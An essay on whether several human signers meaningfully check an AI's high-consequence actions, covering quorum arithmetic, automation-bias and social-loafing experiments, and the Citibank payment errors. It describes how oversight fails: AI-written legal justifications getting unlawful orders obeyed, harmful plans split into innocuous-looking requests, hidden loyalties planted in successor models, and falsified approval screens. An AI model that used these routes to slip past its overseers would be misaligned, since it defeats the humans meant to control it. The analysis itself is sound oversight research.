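# Do the signers understand? Comprehension and rubber-stamping when several people must approve an AI's action

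## What a signature on an AI action is supposed to show

Multi-party approval requires several named people to agree before a system carries out a high-consequence action. Banks use it for large payments, firms that hold cryptocurrency for customers use it for transfers out of their reserves, and nuclear forces use a version of it. Some writers on AI policy now propose it for governments that hand military and administrative work to AI systems, so that several officials would have to approve an order that could do great harm before the AI carried it out.

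A signer, or approver, is a person whose approval counts. The requester is the person or AI system that asks for the approval. Approval often takes the form of a digital signature, a code computed from the exact text of an instruction using the signer's private key. Other software can check this code. The cryptography is reliable, but requiring five officials to sign protects nobody if they approve every request they receive.

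### Why several people

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out drastic actions, and those people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes this reluctance to cooperate as a crucial check on power throughout history and argues that AI could remove it. If robots trained to obey the head of state replace soldiers, a coup no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Replacing part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought's later *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example of the human check, citing the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional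 crisis of 2024 and judging that they probably prevented something worse.

One remedy is to train the AI to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought supports this but sees several ways it could fail. Laws and instructions conflict, and an AI may lack the context to tell whether an order is legal. Commanders may not trust an AI to overrule them. A leader could also use AI to write legal justifications convincing enough that the trained AI follows an unlawful order.

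The 2025 report adds a rule that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. It sketches two ways to do this. In the first, junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, and a general who wants to use many of them has to go through the officers. In the second, a large group of weapons acts as one force, but several people must approve orders to it before they take effect. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court could have the power to veto unlawful orders. The report suggests a similar check inside AI companies, where a model might require sign-off from several people before helping with research that could be used to plant hidden loyalties in its successors.

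These are sketches, and Forethought admits significant uncertainty about which rules would work best. The later piece mentions multi-party authorization only briefly, in a list that also includes geofencing (limits on where a weapon can operate) and a cap on the autonomous force that any one human commands. Neither document covers how many signers there should be or what they should see before approving.

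Forethought warns against training powerful AI to defer completely to a committee that interprets its rules, because the committee could then stage a coup. A panel of signers poses the same risk, because if three approvals are enough, three conspirators hold the power that one person held before. This is a good reason for the AI to keep its own duty to refuse unlawful orders even when a panel must approve its actions.

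### What governments have adopted

As of early October 2026, no one is known to have adopted the proposal, though a government could be using it without disclosing it, since militaries keep many of their procedures secret. Governments' written policies mostly require that a human be involved. According to an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026), enthusiasts and sceptics both want humans in control of military AI but agree much less on how to arrange it.

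The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that the directive supplies no mechanism for meeting this requirement. He argues that supervision becomes a formality when a weapon acts faster than its supervisor can review. He proposes affirmative authorization by a human, but does not ask for more than one. Forethought points out that the Pentagon could rescind the directive at any time, and that no specific rule covers general-purpose AI in the military. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s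 $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

Congress has taken up the question through the annual defense bill. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, before the Senate had begun floor debate. The most notable AI measure in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* is a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would record a bad command after the fact. In October, lawmakers were still receiving appeals such as the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

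Guidance outside the military is similar. In May 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it recommends human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Singapore's framework calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, according to a summary by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

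### Three of five

Suppose a president tells a military AI to cut all communications in the capital's harbour district for twelve hours, because an armed group there is said to be coordinating an attack by phone. The AI works out which mobile masts, cable exchanges and radio bands to disable, writes the instruction and sends it to five officials, three of whom must approve it: the defence minister, the chief of staff of the armed forces, the justice minister, the head of the emergency services and the telecoms regulator.

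A separate program, outside the AI, checks the signatures and releases the command when the third valid one arrives. If three have not arrived within an hour, the order lapses. Both features follow Oktenli's advice to keep the authority check outside the model, so that an adversary cannot persuade the model to skip it, and to abort when authorization does not arrive in time.

Engineers call this arrangement a k-of-n quorum, meaning that at least k of n named signers must approve before the action goes ahead. Here k is 3 and n is 5, so any of ten different trios can release the order. Blocking it also takes three officials (n − k + 1), so if only two refuse, the other three can still cut off the phones in the harbour district. The rule allows for two spare signers because officials travel and fall ill, and if all five had to sign, one missing person could block an urgent and legitimate order.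 The drawback is that a requester who knows the five can go to the most obliging three first.

How much the extra signers help depends on how good each of them is. Suppose the harbour order is one that the officials ought to refuse, and that each of them, independently of the others, would approve it with probability p. The chance that it gets at least three approvals is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

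If p is 10 per cent, the bad order passes a three-of-five quorum about 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single signer. If p is 50 per cent, the quorum makes no difference. If p is 90 per cent, the order passes 99 per cent of the time, so the quorum is worse than a single signer, because only three of the five careless officials need to sign.

That calculation holds only if the officials err independently. Five officials who read the same briefing can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose one false briefing would convince all five in 5 per cent of cases, and that they otherwise behave like the careful officials, with p at 10 per cent. The bad order now passes about 5.8 per cent of the time, and nearly all of that comes from the briefing. Requiring all five signatures would still let the order through whenever the briefing convinced everyone. These figures are invented,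 and experiments are needed to measure how often real second checkers catch what the first one missed.

### Four claims in one signature

When the command goes out with three valid signatures attached, people may take each signature to show any of four things:

1. The order is authentic. It comes from the person entitled to give it, and nobody has altered it on the way.
2. The signer saw the true instruction.
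3. The signer understood what the instruction would do.
4. The signer judged it lawful and wise.

Cryptography can largely establish that an order is authentic. If the president signs the order too, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the president's private key was used to sign that exact text, and changing one character makes the check fail. The officials' signatures show in the same way that their keys were used to sign it. Treating the signatures as authentic still assumes that nobody has stolen a key.

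A valid signature shows that the signer's key signed an instruction, but not what was on the signer's screen. Suppose the justice minister opens a request that reads "harbour district, twelve hours", but because of a software fault or tampering with the display, the underlying instruction covers the whole capital and has no end time. When she approves, her key signs the underlying instruction, and the signature is valid. The system has failed to meet a requirement that security engineers call "what you see is what you sign", which is that the screen a signer reads must faithfully show the instruction the signature authorizes.

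If the screen is repaired, the defence minister reads an accurate list of 140 masts, two exchanges and a set of radio bands. He does not know that ambulances use one of the bands, though the head of the emergency services would have spotted it at once. He also does not know that the electoral commission is counting votes in the district and sends its results through one of the exchanges. He has read every line without understanding what he is approving. Understanding it would be even harder if the AI had requested permissions separately, with one mast for maintenance in the morning and one exchange for rerouting at noon. Oktenli argues that an autonomous system's steps can each look permissible while the sequence causes harm, and that a control that checks the steps one at a time cannot catch this.

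Suppose the chief of staff knows all of this, including the vote count, and signs anyway. He may think his job is to confirm that the order came from the president, much as nuclear launch crews check that an order is authentic and leave others to judge whether it is lawful. He may assume that the justice minister would have objected to any legal problem, or he may fear losing his post. His signature passes the same check as one given after a week of legal advice.

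So the three signatures prove only that three keys were used to approve a particular text. Forethought's case for having signers depends on their judging the request, as a soldier does when refusing an order. That judgment is lost when a machine replaces the soldier, and a quorum that confirms only authenticity does not restore it. Such a quorum may even help a president with bad intentions, who can then point to three officials who agreed. The signers also have less information than the soldiers did, because they see only the request, while troops sent to shut down the exchange might have walked past the building where the count was going on.

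### Rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping here means approving a request without an examination that could have led to refusal. A high approval rate is a poor test for it, because careful signers who receive well-prepared requests can also approve most of them.

Suppose two officials each receive the same hundred requests, two of which they should refuse. The first official reads them all, refuses those two and approves the other 98. The second reads none of them. He refuses ten because they arrive after six in the evening and approves the other 90, including the two bad ones. He is the rubber stamp, even though his approval rate is lower. A better measure is the unsafe approval rate, the share of bad requests that an official approves, which is zero for the first official and 100 per cent for the second.

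The definition may seem harsh in how it sorts the harbour signers. The justice minister was deceived by a false screen, but she did not rubber-stamp if she would have refused on reading something alarming. Concentrating harder would not have helped her, because she needed a screen she could trust. The chief of staff understood everything but felt unable to refuse. He did rubber-stamp, because nothing he found in the request could have changed his answer. Protection from dismissal might have helped him.

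Most rubber-stamping has more ordinary causes than fear. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, which lets errors and omissions through. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, in a model of human involvement in military AI, links this bias to systems that seem reliable enough to defer to. Approval fatigue is the tendency to check requests less carefully as they accumulate. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both named it as a core weakness of asking people to confirm an agent's actions. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because others share it, as when the telecoms regulator sees two approvals already on the harbour order and assumes somebody must have read it.

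## Experiments on whether a second checker helps

Engineers fit spare parts so that one failure doesn't stop a system. If a pump fails one time in ten, two pumps that fail independently will both be out one time in a hundred. The usual case for a second checker relies on the same calculation, which *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) applies to people. If one inspector catches 70 per cent of faults, a second inspector of equal skill, working independently, catches 70 per cent of the remaining 30 per cent, so together they catch 91 per cent. A third brings the total to 97.3 per cent. In general, if each checker catches a fault with probability q, then m independent checkers catch it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m.

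The sum goes wrong when something hides a fault from everyone. Suppose nobody can catch a share c of the faults, however hard they look. Then m checkers catch

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)^m).

With c at 30 per cent and q at 70 per cent, one checker catches 49 per cent of all faults, two catch 64 per cent and three catch 68 per cent. Adding more checkers never raises the share above 70 per cent. In the harbour example, a briefing that leaves out the vote count limits what officials can catch in the same way if they know only what the briefing says. Something similar happened at Citibank in 2020, when three people approved a payment under the same mistaken belief.

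A second checker helps less when some faults are harder to catch than others, even if none is impossible to catch. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each checker catches 95 per cent of the easy ones and 45 per cent of the hard ones. Each checker then catches 70 per cent overall. Two together would catch 91 per cent if their misses were independent, but they catch only about 85 per cent because the second tends to miss the same hard faults as the first.

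In a quorum, as in the harbour example, a signer who spots the problem can also be outvoted. The table shows the chance that a bad request passes if each signer who could spot the problem has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving the request. It assumes that the requester asks every signer and that a refusal only withholds that signer's approval. In the right-hand column, no signer can spot the problem in 30 per cent of bad requests.

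| Approvals needed | Signers err independently | 30% of bad requests deceive everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 51% |
| 2 of 2 | 9% | 36% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 63% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 30% |

A 2-of-5 rule is worse than asking one person, because a bad request passes if any two of the five signers are careless. Requiring all five to approve blocks some good requests even when nobody is away. If each official wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good requests, the panel turns down 23 per cent of them.

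These figures are invented and are based on the assumption that people check as carefully with others as they do alone. Psychologists have tested that assumption, mostly with students and simulated control rooms.

### Two people and one automated aid

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a simple flight simulation for measuring automation bias. Students used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. An automated aid signaled these events and indicated which buttons to press. The experimenters explained that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

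In one experiment, 80 students worked alone, some with the aid and some without. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid raised the overall number of correct responses from about 84 to about 89 in 100, but it made students worse at noticing the events it failed to announce, which are the ones a human check is there to catch.

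Skitka and her colleagues then tested whether a second person would help, with 48 students working alone and 96 in crews of two. Each crew or solo student had six chances to make an omission error, by missing an event that the aid did not announce, and six to make a commission error, by obeying the aid when the gauges or the map contradicted it. An official reviewing the harbour order would make an omission error if he overlooked the ambulances because the AI's briefing never mentioned them. He would make a commission error if he accepted the AI's claim about an armed group when the attached intercepts showed no such group.

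The experimenters also tried some remedies. They told one group of students that they could verify the aid's output, and another that they must. They told a third group to verify it and also taught them about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

Across all conditions, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or the order to verify. Training about the bias reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.31 among those who had to verify and 3.84 among those with ordinary training, but students who received it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The training had no effect on omission errors.

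Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31 per cent. If two people each missed events at that rate independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. An advantage that large should have been easy to see.

The second person in this experiment, though, was more like a colleague looking over a signer's shoulder than a second signer with a separate key. Co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they watched the display, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up in time and get the pilot to act. A companion study at NASA observed the same errors in two-person crews of professional pilots, but had no solo pilots to compare them with. The journal version of the student experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier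 and two colleagues, is often cited as evidence that crews do no better than individuals. It is good evidence that adding a person is not enough by itself, but it doesn't explain why, because nobody recorded how much each crew member was checking.

### Less effort when somebody else is checking

Social loafing is an obvious possible reason a second checker might not help. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey at the Technical University of Berlin set out to measure effort directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016).

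The 36 participants spent 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to supervise an automated system as it diagnosed 144 reaction chambers, one after another. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click open two raw readings, so every check left a record. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this task. Others had a partner doing the same checks at the next workstation and knew only the team's result would count.

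People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both had checked at the solo rate and chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137. Teams were ahead for the first two of the twelve blocks of trials, after which the solo workers checked more and nearly caught up. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many faults they caught.

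Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested people who shared a monitoring task, with and without the expectation of feedback. Without it, they each found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined total was no better than one person's. Cymek told another group that they would get individual feedback on their performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as the solo workers and found about as many failures, and two partners together did better than one person. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had already seen less loafing among people who expected feedback.

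If loafing gets worse as the group grows, adding people could eventually do harm. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 per cent. Crews of two or three still beat a single operator, but larger crews become less reliable than one person. The pattern is easy to reproduce. If one person catches 90 per cent of faults alone, and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, then two or three people together catch 94 per cent, four catch 91 per cent and five catch 83 per cent. The 15-point penalty is assumed, not measured, and the Berlin experiments never went beyond two people, so neither shows that five signers are worse than one.

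### Seeing the first checker's answer

Signers often review a request one after another, so the telecoms regulator may open the harbour order and find two approvals already there. Under blinded review, he would not see them until he had given his own. Cymek's 2024 paper compares the two arrangements in two experiments. Participants worked alone, first in line or second in line, with about 20 people in each group.

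The participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise along with decoy Fs. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that moved with the mouse, which let Cymek record how much of an image people examined and for how long. Only one image in ten contained an E. Cymek added mild time pressure by having the frame around the images change colour if someone took too long.

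In the blinded experiment, people who knew that someone else was also checking worked as hard as people on their own. Solo inspectors found 40 per cent of the targets and teams found 71 per cent. Two independent people performing at the solo rate would have found about 64 per cent (Cymek prints 64.9, but her formula gives 63.7), so the teams did slightly better than expected. The partners' computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. She therefore measured how much two people can contribute when neither is influenced by the other's answers.

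In the nonblinded experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had scripted. Every target was marked correctly for the first three quarters of the session. The marks then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked, as if a good colleague had become tired or distracted. Second inspectors spent 7.02 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.89 seconds first inspectors spent.

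That gap may overstate how much the second inspectors loafed. Solo inspectors took 7.62 seconds, not significantly longer than the second inspectors. Some of the gap may come from the first inspectors working harder because they knew a colleague would see their marks, although their difference from solo inspectors was not significant either. When the marks stopped, the second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets, about the same as the 3.21 that solo inspectors found. Together, the first and second inspectors found 67 per cent, nearly double the solo figure for those nine targets, so a second inspector still helped here despite seeing the first one's answers.

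The second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 over the session, against 1.58 for solo inspectors and 3.84 for first inspectors. Cymek suggests they had become more reluctant to mark anything. In an approval system, a false alarm means refusing a good request, so some of this caution would be welcome. But it could also make an official slow to object to something two colleagues have already approved.

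Cymek found stronger loafing in earlier work with Dietrich Manzey, where people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Those who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less than people working alone and detected fewer defects. They didn't use the effort they saved on their other jobs. The loafing did not appear when the partner's verdicts were hidden. In both versions, teams still found more defects than individuals. Cymek thinks the heavier workload may explain why loafing was stronger here than in the mammogram task, though she has not tested this directly. If she is right, the busier task is a better guide to how a minister will handle an approval request that arrives between meetings.

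The first checker's reliability also affects how carefully the second one checks. In a 1997 experiment that Cymek reviews, people proofread a document that someone else had already proofread. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. An official with a reputation for reading everything may therefore make colleagues who sign later less careful.

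A second check can easily stop being independent, as happens in hospitals. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of required double-checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second nurse's check, which a count of signatures would not reveal. The influenced checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

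The wider evidence on double-checking medicines is thin. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that two people make fewer errors than one when giving medicines, partly because most comparisons did not establish whether the checks were independent. Watson and Sides argue in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries, too, have confidence in two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

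A recent experiment does favour keeping checkers apart. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate at matching one piece of information against another than at analysing and combining several. For signers, comparing the masts on the screen with those in the instruction is a matching task, but the harbour officials most need help with the analysis of what happens to the district without those masts.

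Keeping officials apart stops them from sharing what they know. *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision making process* (Kämmer, 2023) cites studies in which pairs and larger groups beat individuals at diagnosis, and lists a larger pool of knowledge among the reasons teams can do better. The head of the emergency services knows about the ambulance band and the defence minister does not, so a rule against ever discussing the order would be a mistake. The loafing results support a narrower rule, that each official should reach a first judgment before seeing anyone else's.

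### A machine as the first checker

In all the sequential experiments so far, the earlier answer came from a person, or seemed to, whereas officials reviewing an AI's proposal would usually start from a machine's answer. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) comes closer to this situation. Its participants looked for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot arm had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the faults. The robot's inspection was staged, and the experimenters supplied the marks. These were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but later omitted five defects.

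People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. They had spent as long on the boards and uncovered almost as much of each one, and they reported putting in a lot of effort and feeling responsible for the result. The researchers suspect that they looked without fully taking in what they saw. The study was small, with 42 students in the final analysis, but it suggests that screen logs are a poor way to identify careless signers. A record that an official opened every page and stayed for ten minutes would not show whether he was still thinking about what he was reading.

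The robot and human together still did better than a human alone. The robot marked about 95 per cent of defects, while people on their own found about 80 per cent. As with Skitka's automated aid, the loss shows up only in the cases the machine gets wrong.

*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, a review article by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendation without engaging with it. It argues by analogy with human groups. Neither the review nor the robot experiment measures what happens when several people check the same AI recommendation. Each person might loaf because of the machine and a little more because of the others, but the experiments described here looked at these effects separately, so adding them together would be a guess.

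### From inspectors to signers

The Berlin experiments counted a target as found if either partner found it, which is equivalent to an approval rule that lets any one signer block an order. In a three-of-five quorum, blocking an order takes three refusals, so the quorum can do worse than a single signer. The solo inspectors in the blinded mammogram experiment found about 40 per cent of the targets. If signers caught bad orders at that rate and made their mistakes independently, one signer would let through 60 per cent of bad orders, two who both had to approve would let through 36 per cent, and a three-of-five quorum would let through 68 per cent. The experiments therefore give some reason to believe that two people will notice more than one, but the benefit depends on how much power the rule gives to the person who notices.

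These experiments also provide little evidence about shared error, where every checker misses the same fault. Each target in the blinded mammogram experiment was found by several participants, so there were no faults that everyone missed. Skitka's students always had accurate gauges in front of them, but officials reading an AI's briefing may have nothing comparable.

Participants in these studies were mostly students, and none had much to lose by objecting. Each fault was also clear-cut, since a letter was either an E or an F. These experiments tested attention, so they cannot show how often an official would understand an order and sign it anyway, as the chief of staff does in the harbour example, or whether a colleague's refusal would give the official the courage to refuse too.

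The result on individual feedback is probably the most useful one for designing a quorum. The accountability that kept the Berlin participants working included expecting to learn how well they had done. A digital signature identifies who approved an order, but signers can't learn how well they did unless somebody later establishes whether the order should have gone ahead, which may never happen for a secret military order.

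People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and bad orders would presumably be much rarer than the targets in Cymek's task, which appeared in one image in ten. Airport security inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners used to finding something. Planted test requests could do the same for signers, who could also get feedback on their decisions because the people running the test would know the right answers.

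## Citibank, 2020: three approvers and one misread screen

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent the interest, but also about $894 million of principal, three years before the loan was due. Three people had examined and approved the payment.

The case is unusually well documented because some lenders refused to return the money and Citibank sued. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case in New York, published detailed findings in February 2021, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit repeated them almost word for word in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022).

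### An interest payment entered as a full repayment

Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected money from Revlon and passed it on to the lenders. That August, a few lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. Revlon had to pay them interest up to the day of the exchange, and for convenience it decided to pay the other lenders interest too. Nobody was supposed to receive any principal.

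In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest and perhaps only way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, which triggered the interest payments. The staff then had to divert the principal to a "wash account", an internal account for bookkeeping entries in which no cash moves. Afterwards they could rebuild the loan in the system with the remaining lenders.

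Revlon was in such trouble that shares of its loan were trading at 20 to 30 per cent of face value, so a full early repayment would normally have looked very strange. The staff expected to see one this time because they were approving a workaround.

Flexcube also sent payments out of the bank by default, since most of its transactions were payments to outsiders. To keep the principal inside the bank, a user had to set the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields to the wash account, but the team set only PRINCIPAL.

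### Six eyes

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review a payment before it went out. A maker entered the payment, a checker verified the entry, and an approver made a final check. The maker and the checker worked in India for a contractor, Wipro. The approver, Vincent Fratta, was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. This was a three-of-three quorum, so any one of them could have stopped the payment. But the maker had entered the payment himself, so only the checker and the approver were reviewing someone else's work.

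Judge Furman found that all three believed that setting PRINCIPAL to the wash account was enough. When Fratta approved the payment, he noted that the principal was going to the wash account, so he had looked at the relevant setting but misunderstood its effect. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes that the user clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account on the screen. The mistake was easy to make, because someone who wants to keep the principal in the bank and finds a field with that name has little reason to look for the two other fields that also had to be set.

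The maker checked a correct box and left two others blank because he thought one was enough, and the second and third readers thought so too. *Lessons from Citi's Revlon Error* (2021), a commentary from the University of Maryland's business school, incorrectly attributes the error to a contractor who checked the wrong box. That account suggests a slip of the hand, which a second reader would have a good chance of catching.

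Before the money went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The warning did not give an amount or specify whether the funds were interest or principal. The team intended to send interest out of the bank, so the warning matched the payment they thought they were making, and they continued. The same warning would presumably have appeared if they had set all three fields correctly, so even a careful reader could not have used it to detect the mistake.

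The signers saw the true instruction but did not understand what it would do. In the Bybit case of 2025, by contrast, thieves falsified the screen. The Citibank signers were not rubber-stamping. If the maker had left PRINCIPAL blank as well, the checker or Fratta would probably have noticed and refused.

The three approvers, perhaps carelessly, did not look up the rule before moving $894 million. People look things up when they are unsure, and none of the three seems to have been. They also had little time, because the team received the go-ahead just before five in the afternoon and the wires left about an hour later.

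A fourth signer would have helped only if he knew the rule about the three fields. In the shared-error formula, this payment counts among the faults that nobody on the team could catch. If one in ten of the bank's loan staff had known the rule, three more signers chosen at random would have had a 27 per cent chance of including someone who knew it. Three from the same team would probably have had a lower chance. The original signers worked for two employers on two continents, yet they all held the same false belief about Flexcube.

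### Checking against other information

Staff found the error the next day when they reconciled the accounts, comparing the money that had moved with the money that should have moved. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough to cover the interest, so the rest had come from the bank's own funds.

| | Intended | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Interest to lenders | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Principal to lenders | $0 | $894 million |
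| Cash leaving the bank | $7.8 million | about $902 million |

Someone comparing those totals can see that the money has gone without knowing how Flexcube's fields work, even if he shares the signers' false belief. Fratta was in roughly that position. According to Banking Dive's report on the trial, he asked the checker whether the wires had gone to all the lenders and how large the overpayment was. He blamed a technical failure at first, and accepted only later in the day that the cause was human error and that he was one of the people responsible.

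A third person looking at the entry screen repeats the earlier check, because they read the same fields and are likely to make the same assumptions. Checking the account balances adds a record of what the software actually did, which can be right even when everyone has misread the screen.

Reconciliation can miss errors too. If Revlon had asked for the wrong amount of interest, Citibank would have sent that amount and the accounts would have balanced. The comparison also fails if the expected figure comes from the same mistaken entry as the payment. It helps only when the two sources are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

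In this case it also came too late to stop the wires. Lenders kept about $500 million, and Judge Furman ruled that they were entitled to it. In September 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned his ruling because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders that December, as Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records.

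### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times revealed the error the following February in a report that The Irish Times also published, as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

A sanctions filter blocked four small payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before it went through the next business day, missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after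 the credit posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

No money left the bank. Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, reports that Citi confirmed a manual error but not the dollar amount. A spokesperson told her that the bank could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving.

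Recognising the Revlon error on the entry screen took specialist knowledge of Flexcube, but anyone who could see the full figure should have recognised this one. $81 trillion was more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500 (Fortune, 2025). The figure may have been hard for the second official to read, though. The Irish Times' account does not describe his screen, and the people who spoke to the Financial Times called the backup system's interface cumbersome.

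In both cases the entry's reviewers missed the error, and a comparison of accounts revealed it. In 2024 the comparison came early enough for the bank to reverse the mistake by itself.

Two failures at one bank cannot show how well the procedure usually works, because they leave out the bad payments that checkers stopped. The Irish Times reports that Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. A near miss is a payment that a bank processes in the wrong amount but recovers. Former regulators and risk managers called near misses of that size unusual, but banks do not have to report them, so there are no comprehensive public figures to compare with Citi's.

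### Would better training have been enough?

Training is the obvious alternative to changing the software. According to a compliance commentary on JD Supra, a site for legal analysis, Flexcube's training materials explained the three boxes correctly. The commentary criticizes the court for never asking how the three employees had been trained. The criticism is fair, because the payment would have stopped if any one of them had known the rule and applied it, and teaching a rule costs far less than replacing a bank's software.

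But the correct instructions already existed, and three people whose jobs included these payments did not know or remember them. More training might have fixed that for Flexcube, but training works best on known traps, and it would not have taught anyone to delete 15 zeros from a different screen. People are also especially likely to forget the quirks of a screen they hardly ever use.

Over time, Citi's explanation put more weight on the system. In 2020 it attributed the payment to employee error and said it was changing its loan software (Los Angeles Times, 2020). By March 2021 its internal analysis had reinforced the need to upgrade loan operations, BloombergQuint's *Citi Says Revlon Debacle Shows Loan Operations Need Overhaul* reported. That conclusion also suited the bank, because it was already upgrading those systems and regulators had ordered it to fix its controls. Citi has since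 reported moving its wholesale lending to a single platform, Loan IQ, which automates some of the work.

### What a preview would have changed

If Flexcube had calculated the payment's effect in advance and shown Fratta one more line, "Cash leaving the bank: $902 million," he would have realized that something was wrong, even if he had never heard of FRONT or FUND. The figure was more than a hundred times the $7.8 million he was expecting. He would have had the essential information from the next day's reconciliation while he could still refuse the payment.

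The preview would have to use the same rules as the software that sends the money. If a programmer had shared the team's belief and written a preview based only on the PRINCIPAL field, it would have shown $7.8 million and made everyone more confident in the mistake.

The $81 trillion credit suggests that showing people a number may not always be enough, since they can overlook even an absurd one. A stronger safeguard would have the approver enter the expected total, taken from Revlon's instructions, before seeing the calculated one. The software could then hold the payment if the two differed, which would have stopped the Revlon payment without anyone having to notice the discrepancy.

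The same kind of misunderstanding could affect the harbour order. Suppose the order says "twelve hours", but the network software applies that limit only to the mobile masts, so the exchanges stay off until an engineer restores them. All five officials could read the order closely and still approve an indefinite shutdown. A preview listing when each site would come back on would expose the problem.

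The wider effects would be harder to preview. A bank can add up the cash leaving its accounts, but the officials could not work out from a timetable of masts and exchanges how ambulances would be affected.

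## Bybit, 2025: signers shown one transaction and signing another

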